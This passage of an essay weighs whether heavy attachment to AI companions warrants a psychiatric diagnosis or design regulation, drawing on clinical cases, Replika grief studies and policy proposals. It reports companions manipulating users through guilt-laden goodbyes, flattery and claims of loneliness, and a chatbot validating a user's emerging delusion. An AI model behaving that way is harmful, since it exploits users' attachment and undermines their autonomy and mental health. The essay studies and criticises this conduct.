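Impairment can also come from other people's disapproval. Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that many users hide their AI relationships from family and friends because of stigma. If A's friends discover the nightly conversations, find them pathetic and stop calling, A has lost friends, just as B has. A crude impairment rule would then count A as a case, although A's behaviour hasn't changed. The DSM's general definition excludes behaviour that merely offends society, but a clinician has to notice that the exclusion applies.

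It helps to ask what damage would remain if nobody objected to the attachment. B would still miss work, but A would not have lost friends. The answer is less clear in a marriage. A husband who objects to his wife's chatbot may be prejudiced, or he may be lonely because she spends every evening with it.

Finally, what counts as a normal life varies with age and culture. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) says companions can give teenagers a place to explore identity and rehearse difficult social situations, but it also cites research linking them to dependence and social withdrawal. A 15-year-old who practises asking someone out is using the chatbot well. If the practice goes on for two years and replaces the asking, it has become avoidance, but there is no clear point at which that happens. Spending the same amount of time alone with a chatbot might be normal for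 a retired widower who has always liked his own company.

Culture affects the judgement in a similar way. In a community that expects everyone to marry, preferring a chatbot may look like a failure to function, while elsewhere it is one way of being single. Patterns of use can also mislead. Vasiliu notes that unreliable internet access encouraged binge use in the Zimbabwean study, so a student who chats for six hours when the connection works may be doing so because of a bad network rather than poor self-control.

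Supporters of the criterion cannot remove this variation, but it also affects other conditions. *What are Mental Disorders?*, a 2024 paper on culture and diagnosis, observes that how much suffering people regard as pathological varies by era and culture. The sensible response is to ask what the person wants to be able to do and has stopped doing, rather than compare their life with an average one.

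### Harm without an inner dysfunction

Even if B is plainly impaired, B may not have a mental disorder. Jerome Wakefield, a scholar of psychiatry and social work at New York University, gives the best-known account of the difference. He defines a disorder as a "harmful dysfunction", and a condition must be both harmful and a dysfunction to qualify. *Defining mental disorder* explains that a condition is harmful if it injures or deprives the person by the standards of their culture, and a dysfunction if some internal mechanism fails to do what evolution designed it to do. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* illustrates this with two people who are both impaired because they cannot read. One has a reading disorder because an internal mechanism has failed, while the other never learned to read and has no disorder.

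Functional impairment is damage to a person's life, whereas dysfunction is a fault inside the person. *What is in a name?*, a 2025 review of fifty years of definitions, found that some authors use the two terms interchangeably. Wakefield keeps them apart because, as *Should Behavior Harmful to Others Be a Sufficient Criterion of Mental Disorders?* explains, psychiatrists could pathologise whatever their society dislikes if harm by social standards were enough to make a condition a disorder.

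People have an innate tendency to attach themselves to whoever comforts them, and a chatbot is always available and its replies are usually kind. So B's attachment may be a normal response to something new rather than a sign that anything inside B has failed.

Wakefield has considered this possibility for addiction. The psychologist Marc Lewis had argued that addiction is not a brain disease, because it arises from the brain's normal capacities for seeking pleasure and forming habits. Wakefield (2017), in *Can the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis Explain Why Addiction is a Medical Disorder?*, replied that it is still a medical disorder. He later offered an analogy, which the science blogger Neuroskeptic (2020), in *Mental Disorder in a Healthy Brain*, turned into a story. A newly hatched gosling follows the first thing it sees. One gosling sees a fox first, and from then on ignores its mother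 and runs after foxes. Its brain has worked as it should, since goslings naturally imprint on the first moving thing they see. But Wakefield thinks the gosling now has a mental disorder, because even if every fox disappeared, it would still not follow its mother.

The analogy suggests a test for B. If the app closed tomorrow and B soon went back to work and friends, the problem lay mostly in B's surroundings. If B went on neglecting both and searched for another chatbot, that would be stronger evidence that something in B had changed. By this test, the teenagers who lost interest in Character.AI once they made friends had no disorder. The man with five lovers probably had no disorder specific to chatbots, because he could redirect his attachment within days.

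Critics doubt that Wakefield's account can deal with novel environments at all. The psychologists Lilienfeld and Marino (1999), in *Essentialism Revisited*, listed mismatches between evolutionary design and new surroundings among the cases it cannot explain. The philosopher Kern (2025), in *Functional Indeterminacy, Addiction, and the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis*, argues that if a drug "hijacks" the mechanisms of pleasure and desire, those mechanisms must still be working, so it is debatable whether anything has failed. He adds that a trait can have several functions at once, and may perform one well and another badly. The heart, for example, beats, pumps blood and keeps the animal alive. He suspects that the problem is especially acute for internet use and "troubled love", and an attachment to a chatbot can be both.

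Kern's argument applies to B. B's attachment is working if the function of attachment is to keep people close to whatever reliably comforts them, but it has failed if the function is to keep them close to someone who can protect them, because a chatbot cannot sit with B in hospital. Evolutionary history does not clearly favour either description. Choosing between them partly means deciding what relationships are for, which is the kind of value judgement that Wakefield wanted to confine to the word "harmful".

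The DSM does not make impairment decisive either. Amoretti and Lalumera (2019) point out that its general definition treats distress and disability as usual rather than necessary, so a disorder without harm is possible in principle. *Moving towards ICD-11 and DSM-V* gives the example of a man with schizophrenia who hears commands from God but functions well and is not distressed. A user who heard such commands from a chatbot could likewise be ill and still keep a job, so clinicians would need to look for delusions as well as harm.

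These arguments count against defining mental disorder by impairment, but much less against using impairment to decide who needs help. A teacher will teach an illiterate adult even when no mechanism has failed, and a doctor can help B return to work without knowing whether B's attachment system is broken.

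## The case against any new diagnosis

If a doctor can help B without deciding whether B has a disorder, psychiatry may not need a new diagnosis. Some opponents think that talk of AI addiction turns an ordinary new habit into an illness. Others accept that chatbots cause serious harm, but think clinicians can describe it with existing diagnoses, as long as they record the chatbot's part in it.

### A new habit and borrowed criteria

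The first argument, from Ciudad-Fernández and colleagues' "AIholic" paper, is that new technologies have repeatedly set off moral panics, especially when they spread suddenly and changed people's daily lives. ChatGPT was little more than two years old when the paper appeared in 2025, and researchers had already developed at least four scales to measure addiction to it. All four followed the criteria for substance use disorders.

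Ciudad-Fernández compared this to diagnosing an addiction to dance with the criteria for heroin, according to Bursa's *Study* (2025), a Romanian newspaper report. A keen dancer thinks about dancing all day, practises more every year and is miserable when injured. On a scale modelled on drug use, those answers would look like salience, tolerance and withdrawal. Billieux, one of the paper's three authors, had already written a chapter on the general problem with Flayelle, Schimmenti and others, *The Pitfalls of Recycling Substance-Use Disorder Criteria to Diagnose Behavioral Addictions*.

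The three researchers require convincing evidence of four things before anyone calls a behaviour addictive: negative consequences, impaired control, psychological distress and functional impairment. They found no robust evidence of these for ChatGPT or other conversational bots. They warn that a premature label could lead to unnecessary treatment and excessive regulation of useful tools. Bursa adds stigma to these risks and reports that heavy use often accompanied curiosity, a wish to learn or healthy ways of coping.

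Ciudad-Fernández has since studied social media use among 190,335 people aged 11 to 15 in 40 countries. Diari València's *UV debunks myth about social media* quotes him as saying that thinking about Instagram on waking, or wanting a little more time on it each day, does not make someone addicted. He regards loss of control, conflict and distress as the real warning signs. If chatbot use works the same way, a scale that counts both enthusiasm and these warning signs toward one score will classify many enthusiasts as addicts.

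These criticisms count more against the scales than against the condition, because a bad questionnaire can miscount a problem that exists. Bursa's headline that chatbots "are not addictive" also goes further than the paper's complaint that nobody has shown that they are. Shen and colleagues have since added a little evidence by collecting accounts from Reddit, but these cannot replace the clinical studies that the "AIholic" paper found missing.

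### The chatbot as a contributing factor

*Chatbot Addiction and Its Impact on Psychiatric Diagnosis*, a September 2025 commentary in Psychiatric Times, opposes new diagnoses from a much more alarmed point of view. It likens AI companies to drug cartels and free chatbots to a pusher's free samples at the schoolyard. Yet the commentary says it is "far too early" to add chatbot addiction, or chatbot-induced psychosis, mania or eating disorders, to the DSM or ICD. Chatbots had been widely available for only three years, and there were very few systematic studies of their psychiatric effects.

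The commentary instead proposes that clinicians consider chatbots as part of standard differential diagnosis, the process of weighing possible explanations for a patient's symptoms. Whenever symptoms first appear or get worse, the clinician should ask whether a chatbot contributed. For compulsive use, the commentary suggests borrowing from the treatment of other behavioural addictions.

A doctor can know that chatbots harm some patients without knowing which symptoms occur together, how long they last or who recovers without help. A diagnosis needs at least some of that knowledge, so it is consistent to call attachment to a chatbot an addiction and treat it like one, but refuse to list it as a disorder.

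Existing diagnoses may also guide treatment better than a new one would. In *How to Talk to Patients About Their AI Use*, the Harvard psychiatrist Torous describes how the same chatbot can worsen different illnesses. A patient with obsessive-compulsive disorder may ask it for reassurance, which brings brief relief but strengthens the need to ask again. A depressed patient may go over the same dark thoughts with a chatbot that never changes the subject. Someone with social anxiety may use it to avoid people. All three might chat for three hours a night, and diagnosing them all with AI addiction would hide the differences that matter for treatment.

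### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

"AI psychosis" is in neither diagnostic manual, but the press and many researchers already use the term, so it gives some idea of the effects of naming a condition early. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a popular label for psychotic symptoms, mostly delusions, that begin or worsen during intensive chatbot use. In the reported cases, people believed that they were uncovering hidden truths, that the AI was conscious or divine, or that it loved them back. A person can love a chatbot without being delusional, though an unshakeable certainty that it returns the love might be a delusion.

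One complaint about the term "AI psychosis" is that it covers too much. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) defined it as the start or worsening of "adverse psychological/psychiatric symptoms" after intense or prolonged use of AI, although the paper suggested that "LLM-induced psychological destabilisation" might be more precise. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (Nielsen and Osler, 2026) objects that an anxious patient does not become psychotic by worrying more and sleeping less. The patient can still tell what is real and usually knows that the worry is excessive.

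Nielsen and Osler also doubt that delusions should be grouped together just because they are all about AI. People with schizophrenia, delusional disorder or Alzheimer's disease may all be convinced that the neighbours are spying on them, but nobody has proposed a "neighbour psychosis", and the three conditions may need different treatment. The objection that many of the cases involve only delusions is less persuasive. According to the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?*, delusions are one of four main types of psychotic symptom, and one type is enough for psychosis.

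The name also suggests a cause. Torous treats psychosis, and when he read about AI psychosis in the news he expected a wave of patients. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026), he says that it never came. He and two co-authors separate four roles that a chatbot can have:

- **Catalyst:** it triggers psychosis in someone with no history of it.
- **Amplifier:** it worsens an existing illness, for example by keeping a patient awake all night with a romance.
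- **Co-author:** it develops a story with the user that encourages risky acts.
- **Object:** the delusion is about the chatbot, as when someone who is developing schizophrenia decides that it has supernatural powers.

In the last example, taking the chatbot away would probably not stop the schizophrenia. Torous thinks that only the first role is true AI psychosis and that it is very rare. The press uses the term whenever AI is involved, and he fears that this draws attention away from the few people a chatbot may have made ill. However, what he sees in his clinic may not hold elsewhere. In *Technological folie à deux* (2025), by Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, two psychiatrists on the team report similar problems among patients with emerging psychosis and mania in British clinics, though they add that causes are hard to infer from such reports.

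Clinicians wary of the term have compared it with two earlier labels. In the United States, diagnoses of bipolar disorder in children rose steeply from the mid-1990s, after some psychiatrists began to interpret chronic irritability as a form of mania. Many of these children took powerful drugs. DSM-5 introduced a separate diagnosis for severe irritability in 2013, partly to reverse the trend. Police officers and medical examiners used the second label, "excited delirium", to explain why agitated people had died in custody, often after officers had restrained them. The American Medical Association rejected it as a diagnosis in 2021.

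Neither comparison is exact. Childhood bipolar disorder stretched a diagnosis that was already official, and "excited delirium" shielded the police from blame, whereas "AI psychosis" puts blame on the company. But a doctor who thinks the chatbot explains everything could miss developing schizophrenia, much as doctors mistook irritable children for manic ones. And like "excited delirium", the term "AI psychosis" can lead people to assume what caused the harm before anyone has investigated.

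Defenders of the term reply that chatbots bring something new because they answer the user, whereas a television never answers a viewer who thinks it is talking to him. Au Yeung and colleagues argue that a chatbot can help build the delusion. They admit that psychiatry has a close analogy in *folie à deux*, in which two people share and reinforce one delusion. The analogy suggests that chatbots are a new route to a familiar condition, which clinicians can record without a new diagnosis.

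### A woman looking for her brother

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had never been psychotic. She took a stimulant for attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder and an antidepressant. After 36 hours on call without enough sleep, she began using ChatGPT, partly to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind a digital version of himself.

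She spent another night awake with ChatGPT, pressing it to "unlock" information about her brother. It warned her that it could not replace him, but it also told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging and, as her conviction grew, that she was not crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and sure she could talk to him. The delusions disappeared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days with a diagnosis of "unspecified psychosis" and a note to rule out bipolar disorder.

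The "unspecified" diagnosis was accurate. Ms. A had lost sleep, taken a stimulant, grieved for her brother and spent a night talking to a chatbot that encouraged her, and nobody could say how much each had contributed. The diagnosis also did not prevent treatment.

Ms. A's outpatient psychiatrist then stopped the antipsychotic and restarted the stimulant, and she went back to long conversations with ChatGPT. Three months later, after losing sleep on a trip, she had the same delusion about her brother and returned to hospital. Supporters of a new name could argue that "AI psychosis" on her chart might have warned the psychiatrist about the chatbot. But the name could also have drawn attention away from the stimulant, the lost sleep and the stopped antipsychotic, which also preceded the relapse. A note listing every suspected factor would have been a better warning.

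### Sofia and Stevie

The second case is closer to ordinary attachment. The Society of Digital Psychiatry's *SODP Learning Collaborative on Patient AI Use*, published on the blog of the medical publisher JMIR, presents Sofia, a 37-year-old freelance copy-editor with long-standing social anxiety, as a case for clinicians to discuss. She began using a general chatbot for work and to invent fantasy worlds, and named it Stevie. In the fifth week Stevie wrote that their conversations felt "a bit like dating, in the best way", and Sofia agreed. Soon she was spending one to three hours with it most evenings, writing stories in which both appeared, and she called it her girlfriend.

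Her mood improved, she was less anxious and she wrote more. She also stopped asking her older sister for reassurance every day, which she took as progress. It may have been, or she may have started seeking the same reassurance from a partner who was always available.

In the fifth month, a platform update made Stevie formal and distant and apparently disrupted its memory of Sofia. She tried to rebuild Stevie on two other platforms and failed. Within three weeks she had symptoms consistent with a depressive episode. She no longer enjoyed reading, slept too much and withdrew almost entirely from her sister and friends. She told her doctor that she had lost someone close to her, but did not at first explain that it was an AI.

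She still spent hours a day trying to restore Stevie, found it unrewarding and could not easily stop. This resembles compulsion, as a supporter of an addiction diagnosis would point out, but it also resembles the searching and yearning of bereaved people, and it began only after the loss. A clinician can diagnose depression without judging that loving Stevie was an illness. That existing diagnosis covers her most severe symptoms and has established treatments. The clinician can add that the loss of an AI companion set off the depression and that months of relying on Stevie may have left her with less human support.

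### When grief for a chatbot is ordinary grief

Sofia's reaction is easier to judge when compared with those of other people who lost a companion. In February 2023, after an order from the Italian data protection authority, Replika removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Companions that had returned a user's advances now answered "let's change the subject". In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February.

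Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, and from roughly a quarter of all posts to well over a third. There was no such rise in the same weeks of 2022. The researchers read 100 of the posts their software had classified as sad. In 60, the writer was sad about changes to their Replika, and in the other 40, about losing it altogether. Posts with terms suggesting mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, but those 63 were only 0.65% of the posts after the change.

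Together, the studies make grief a reasonable description of the users' distress, although many asked for refunds and might simply have been angry about losing a feature they had paid for. The 120 Replika users in that survey expected to mourn their companion more than other technologies, even though they thought losing a favourite app or car would disappoint them about as much, so disappointment does not explain the difference. In a later experiment, the researchers asked 320 users of companion apps to imagine an update. Those whose companion turned cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, against 8 when nothing changed, and the score fell to 39 if they could restore the old version. The losses in the survey and experiment were imagined, and the Reddit study cannot prove that the update caused the distress.

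The loss also seems to matter more when the chatbot was a partner. De Freitas compares the Replika episode with OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4 by GPT-5. Both provoked a backlash, but Replika's users were sadder and more often felt that their companion was gone. In both groups, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as a partner.

The DSM excludes an expectable response to a common loss from its definition of mental disorder. Losing a chatbot is not yet common, but grief seems expectable among people who had a close bond with one. When many users react the same way to the same event, it is implausible that each has developed a separate inner dysfunction. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* likewise suggests that distress after the sudden loss of a digital support may be both an expected response and a consumer protection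 issue.

It makes sense to judge such grief by the same signs as any other. Sadness, anger and a wish to have the companion back are ordinary, even if they last for weeks. Suicidal thoughts are urgent whatever the person has lost. Someone who, like Sofia, can no longer enjoy anything or face other people may be depressed as well as grieving. A user who believes that the old companion is trapped on a server and calling for help needs an assessment for psychosis. Prolonged grief disorder, which DSM-5-TR does recognise, would not apply in any of these cases, because it requires that a person has died.

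The Reddit posts cannot show how long individual users grieved. Replika also offered the old version back to existing users in late March 2023, so for many of them the loss was temporary, which is rarely true of other bereavements.

### What clinicians should ask

Clinicians can record the chatbot's part only if they know about it, and patients often do not mention it. Saba and Weeks (2026), in *Patients use AI-clinicians should ask how*, recommend asking. In Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026), Saba suggests telling patients that many people now use tools like ChatGPT for emotional support, and then asking whether they have tried it. The therapist should sound curious, since patients who expect disapproval will say little. The therapist can then ask what helped and what did not. The answers may reveal marital problems, or suicidal thoughts the patient has told only the chatbot.

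Torous's group gave more than 100 clinicians a short case about a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who had left his support groups and now talked to a chatbot for hours every night. Most responded with curiosity, but many did not ask about the amount and pattern of use. The group recommends five areas:

- **Dose and pattern:** How often do you use it, for how long, and at what time of day or night?
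- **Content:** What do you talk about, and do you keep returning to the same topics?
- **Function:** What do you get from it, and how do you feel afterwards?
- **Substitution:** Has it replaced anything that used to help, such as a group or a friend?
- **The chatbot:** Which one is it, and would you share a transcript?

The question about substitution would have been useful while Sofia was still happy. A clinician could have asked what had happened to Sofia's daily calls with her sister without suggesting that anything was wrong with Stevie.

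Many psychologists already have such conversations. The American Psychological Association, which is separate from the psychiatrists' association that publishes the DSM, surveyed 1,242 licensed psychologists in April 2026. More than three-quarters said patients discuss AI in therapy, according to the association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*. It also found that 22% had patients who use chatbots for friendship and 13% had patients who use them for intimate relationships. Among psychologists whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 36% said patients were developing some dependency and 15% said patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, but 68% had patients who felt supported or validated.

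These are percentages of psychologists, not of patients, so a psychologist with one dependent patient among fifty would count towards the 36%. The response rate was only 6.3%, and psychologists who had seen striking cases may have been more willing to respond. The survey shows that clinicians are seeing the problem, but not how common it is.

### Whether cases would go uncounted and untreated

Going without a diagnosis also has disadvantages. Au Yeung and colleagues, who also set out reasons for caution, argue that recognising AI psychosis could prompt clinicians to ask about chatbots, give researchers common criteria, help regulators log harms and persuade insurers that the problem is real. A diagnosis of AI addiction could bring the same benefits. Without one, a hospital may record one patient under depression, another under anxiety and a third under psychosis, and nobody will notice what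 they have in common.

Opponents can answer that doctors already count harms of this kind. When a medicine damages someone's liver, the doctor reports liver damage and the name of the medicine, and regulators look for patterns. No one has to invent a new liver disease for each drug. A system for chatbots could record depression, the product and the update in the same way.

Researchers have already made a count of this kind without an official diagnosis, although they needed a working definition. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* describes a search of the records of 215,712 patients receiving mental health care, first by algorithm and then by hand. The search found 73 patients whose records met the criteria, and the researchers classified 28 of them, or 0.013% of all the patients, as having AI psychosis. The most common diagnosis among the 28 was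 unspecified psychosis, which was also Ms. A's diagnosis.

The count is probably too low because a search can find only what clinicians have written down. Au Yeung and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. The two figures measure different things, and OpenAI's does not imply that ChatGPT caused the symptoms. But the gap is large enough that many patients could have been missed because their doctors never asked about chatbot use. Asking routinely and recording the answer in a standard place would help more than a new diagnosis that clinicians did not think to make.

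Treatment is harder to guarantee. Ms. A and Sofia both had symptoms that fitted an existing category, but B, who misses work over a chatbot and is neither depressed nor anxious, may not have any. ICD-11 has a residual category for other disorders due to addictive behaviours, which a clinician could use if B has lost control. This would be a compromise, since it accepts that B has an addiction without recognising AI addiction as a separate condition. If an insurer refuses to pay for a residual code, B could still go untreated, and opponents of a new diagnosis have no complete answer to that.

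Opponents of a new diagnosis can point out that a diagnostic label can harm patients too. Veldmeijer, Frances and van Os (2026) warn in *The future of psychiatric diagnosis and self-understanding* that some people identify so strongly with a psychiatric classification that they begin to act in line with it. A 15-year-old who is told she is an AI addict may conclude that she cannot stop, even though some teenagers on Character.AI stopped without treatment.

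## The case for regulating product design instead of diagnosing users

Diagnosing a 15-year-old with AI addiction would place the fault in her. Supporters of design regulation think the law should examine the app she uses. They ask whether the company has built features that exploit attachment, which a regulator can determine without knowing anything about her mental health.

Focusing on the user can also help the company in court. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) note in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* that makers of video games and other products have defeated lawsuits by arguing that the plaintiffs were already prone to obsessive behaviour. A company could use a plaintiff's earlier diagnosis of depression in the same way. If the court instead asks whether the design was reasonable, the company has to explain why it sold a product that would predictably reach vulnerable people.

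### How a design could cause harm

Knox and colleagues, most of them at the University of Texas at Austin, describe how causes such as commercial incentives produce a harmful trait in an AI companion, and how that trait harms the user or other people. One such trait is "high attachment anxiety", meaning that the companion behaves like a needy or jealous partner. For example, a company may take a model that has learned from many stories about jealous lovers and train it further to maximise the time people spend with it. The chatbot then complains when the user goes offline or mentions a date. The user goes out less to avoid these complaints, and friendships suffer.

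Under one definition, an AI companion harms someone who ends up worse off than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison matters most for regulation. A lonely man may be better off with a clingy companion than with none, but its maker has still harmed him if it could have sold him one that encouraged him to see his friends.

Knox and colleagues offer each link in the chain as a hypothesis for others to test, for instance in trials that vary a chatbot's behaviour. They drew some of the traits from science fiction. Regulators can use the chain to decide what to investigate, but it does not establish that clingy AI companions isolate people.

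### The features that build attachment

AI companions that make users feel guilty or claim to miss them appeal to people's wish to protect anything that seems vulnerable. Knox and colleagues cite an experiment in which people more often left a small robot switched on if it had fearfully objected to being switched off. They also quote a Replika user who worried about what would become of the companion if the user could no longer log in. The companion had said it would be alone.

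Character.AI has used similar language outside the chat. Shen and colleagues quote a warning that appeared in 2025 when someone tried to delete an account. It listed the characters, messages and memories the user would lose, along with "the love that we shared". One user found this "weirdly manipulative" and thought it would make children reconsider at the last moment. The company can hardly blame an unpredictable model for this warning, because it was a notice from the platform.

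Flattery and agreement make people feel valued and right. Companies often train chatbots on people's ratings of their replies, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them. In the study by Shen and colleagues, one person who struggled with self-esteem became hooked on endless compliments. Knox and colleagues distinguish flattery from unconditional warmth, since a companion can stay friendly while telling users that they are wrong, so a rule against flattery would not require companions to be cold.

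Persistent memory lets an AI companion bring up a birthday or an inside joke months later. In a 2026 report produced with a law clinic at the French university Sciences Po, the European consumer organisation BEUC describes this as a way of simulating intimacy. Memory also makes the companion harder to leave, because a rival app has no information about the user.

Unprompted messages bring back people who have stopped chatting. BEUC's testers posed as a user who described domestic violence, and Character.AI still sent reminder emails and follow-up messages after a period of inactivity. BEUC's report links such messages and round-the-clock availability to compulsive use and lost sleep, but its tests did not measure either outcome.

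### What happens when users say goodbye

The best evidence on any of these features concerns what happens when users leave. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots. Between 11.5% and 23.2% of conversations in three datasets contained a farewell, and the share rose above half in some of the longest ones. An app therefore often receives a clear signal that one of its most engaged users is about to leave.

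The researchers then had GPT-4o play the user in 200 conversations on each of six popular companion apps. After four exchanges, GPT-4o said goodbye, and two of the researchers classified the app's reply. They judged 59% of the replies manipulative on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. They found none on Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The study's main figure, 37.4%, is the average for the other five apps, and including Flourish would lower it to 31.2%.

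Some of these replies were mild. The most common type suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as a friend might by saying "You're leaving already?" On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose from popular characters, so a clingy reply could reflect the character's personality as well as the app's design.

The researchers tested whether such replies work by asking 1,161 adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie answered with either a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative lines from the apps. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 adults saw the same five lines, or a plainer neutral one, in an imaginary app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it.

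| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed (seconds) | Average messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 | 0.2 | 46 |
| Hint that the companion has one more thing to say | 98 | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabbing the user's arm and refusing to let them go | 63 | 1.6 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 43 | 1.0 | 48 |
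| Plea that the companion exists only for the user | 42 | 0.9 | 70 |

All five lines kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral farewell did, and enjoyment did not explain the difference. Curiosity explained part of the hint's effect, and anger explained some of the extra messages. In three-quarters of the 250 continued conversations that the researchers read, the participant repeated that they wanted to leave, and many did so politely.

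Even the hint kept people for less than 90 seconds longer on average. The study shows that a chatbot's reply can delay someone who has decided to leave, but it did not measure loneliness, sleep or dependence. No one yet knows whether getting such replies every night harms users.

The results in the table are a problem for a regulator who relies on complaints. The hint kept people longest, yet it made them no more inclined to quit the app than a neutral farewell did. The plea put people off strongly and kept them for the shortest time of the five. A ban on guilt-inducing goodbyes would remove lines that users already dislike, but could leave the hint, the most effective line, in place.

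### Proposals for regulation

In its report, BEUC calls for a ban on addictive design and exploitative personalisation in the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law. It also wants stricter rules for more immersive companions. Its testers posed as three vulnerable users over six weeks, each on a different app. Replika responded well to talk of suicide and refused sexual conversations about minors, but it had many features likely to foster dependence. Users earned daily rewards, the companion rose through levels as they chatted, and prompts to subscribe increased at moments of emotional or sexual intensity. The tests used only one invented user per app, so they cannot rank the products fairly, but they show that an app with good crisis safeguards can still have a design that encourages attachment.

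*Who profits when AI earns your trust?* (Goutbeek, 2026), a European Policy Centre paper, makes three proposals for the same law. The first would restrict advertising on AI products that people use for emotional support. Advertising revenue grows with the time people spend chatting, whereas a company funded by subscriptions pays for the computing behind every reply and has less reason to prolong the conversation.

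A restriction on advertising would remove one incentive to exploit attachment but leave others. BEUC found that Replika used intimacy to sell subscriptions. In the farewell study, Replika carried no advertising but had more than twice as many manipulative replies as Chai, which did carry it.

Goutbeek's second proposal is a duty of care based on how people use a system, regardless of how the company markets it. Companies would have to avoid chatbots that present themselves as in love with the user or make the user feel guilty for saying goodbye. They would also have to plan for when a companion shuts down and let users take their data elsewhere.

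The third proposal is an independent safety rating modelled on Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test results for new cars since 1997. Euro NCAP cannot ban a car, but its ratings influence buyers. When the Rover 100 received one star, demand collapsed and the manufacturer stopped making it. A similar body could test AI companions for flattery, manipulation and poor responses to users in crisis, including in long conversations and in languages other than English.

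Engineers have also begun to write guidance. Standard 7014.1-2026 from IEEE (2026), an international engineering association, covers "emulated empathy" in general-purpose AI that companies market as a partner, companion or assistant. Its working group set out to give practical ethical recommendations for a product's life from conception onwards. The standard is a recommended practice, so companies don't have to follow it, but a regulator could use it as a benchmark for responsible design.

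### Telling useful features from unreasonable ones

Most of these features are also reasons people like companions. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that compassion can make a companion both effective and harmful. Sofia valued Stevie's memory, and an unprompted morning message might be the best part of the day for User C, who is housebound. A law against every feature that builds attachment would effectively ban companions.

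Some designs are objectionable whether or not they injure anyone. When a user says goodbye, a reply designed to keep them from leaving interferes with their choice. American and European regulators already use the term "dark patterns" for designs that undermine consumers' autonomy, and both these replies and the delete-account warning fit that description. A regulator needs no psychiatric evidence to object to such designs, and users would lose little if they were removed. The companion Flourish manages without manipulative goodbyes.

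Declarations of love are harder to judge. They may deceive a user who believes them, but someone who chooses a jealous vampire for a roleplay knows the jealousy is fiction. Character.AI has offered a character called "possessive boyfriend". Knox and colleagues warn against satisfying users' every immediate wish, which they compare to giving a cigarette to a smoker who wants to quit. Their warning is a good reason to help users who want to cut down, but a weaker reason to take a character away from adults who are happy with it.

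It can also be unclear whose design is at fault. According to *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of roleplay on Character.AI, the platform, the character's creator and the user all shape a character's behaviour. Some creators warn in the character's greeting that they do not fully control what it says. But the platform is in the best position to test thousands of conversations and change how all its characters respond, so it makes sense to hold it responsible for general patterns in what they say, though not necessarily for every line.

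A companion AI can offer memory, warmth and constant availability without deceiving users or stopping them from leaving. Legislators need evidence of harm to restrict these features, and they have to weigh that harm against what users would lose. Restrictions can also cause distress, as the removal of Replika's erotic roleplay did. Applying a new rule to new companions first, or giving existing users time to adjust, would make such distress less likely.

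### Whether diagnosis comes back

Psychiatric concepts can return once the law requires evidence of harm. BEUC wants the EU's AI Act to cover psychological harm even when there is no physical injury, and suggests mental health standards that might draw on WHO definitions. It also points out that, in the European Commission's examples, significant harm is likely because a companion can cause dependency and addiction. If a company disputed that its users were addicted, the regulator could face the same argument psychiatrists have had over gaming. Goutbeek's duty of care would require companies to refer users to professional help when appropriate, so someone would have to judge which users need it.

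Supporters can reply that governments regulate the risks of many products without identifying patients. They can crash-test cars, for example, without knowing which drivers have fragile bones. A regulator could similarly test an app by saying goodbye to it 200 times and publishing how it responds. It could also compare how often users of different designs lose sleep, miss work, or try and fail to delete their accounts. These comparisons would use averages for large groups, so nobody would have to decide whether a particular user was ill.

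This is a good reply if the tests predict harm. Goutbeek cites research in which five-star cars had a 23% lower proportion of serious injuries than two-star cars. There is no comparable evidence that tests of chatbots' goodbyes predict harm. An app could earn a better rating by switching to cheerful farewells and still keep people up just as late with flattery. A rating body would therefore have to track how users fare as well as test the chatbot. It could measure functional impairment and distress without treating either as a diagnosis.

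Better design does less for people a companion has already harmed. User B, who has dropped friends and missed work, may still need a clinician. If B sues for compensation, B will have to prove what the app did to B, not just that it is risky on average.

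## Whether questionnaires and classifiers can find the line

Anyone who wants to treat harmed users, count them or compare the apps they use has to distinguish harmed users from people who are merely fond of a chatbot. Researchers mostly rely on questionnaires. Companies can also run classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, over their users' conversations. Either way, someone has to choose a cut-off, the score above which a person counts as a case.

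### What the main scales measure

Vasiliu found at least seven questionnaires for problematic chatbot use, and there are others. Researchers have translated or adapted each of the four below. A higher score on any of these four means a more severe problem.

| Scale | Items and answers | Content | Impairment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 11 items, each from 1 to 5 | Preoccupation, loss of control and damage to daily life | Included |
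| PUCAI-6 (Problematic Use of Conversational AI) | 6 items, from 1 (very rarely) to 5 (very often) | One item for each of six signs of addiction | One item of the six |
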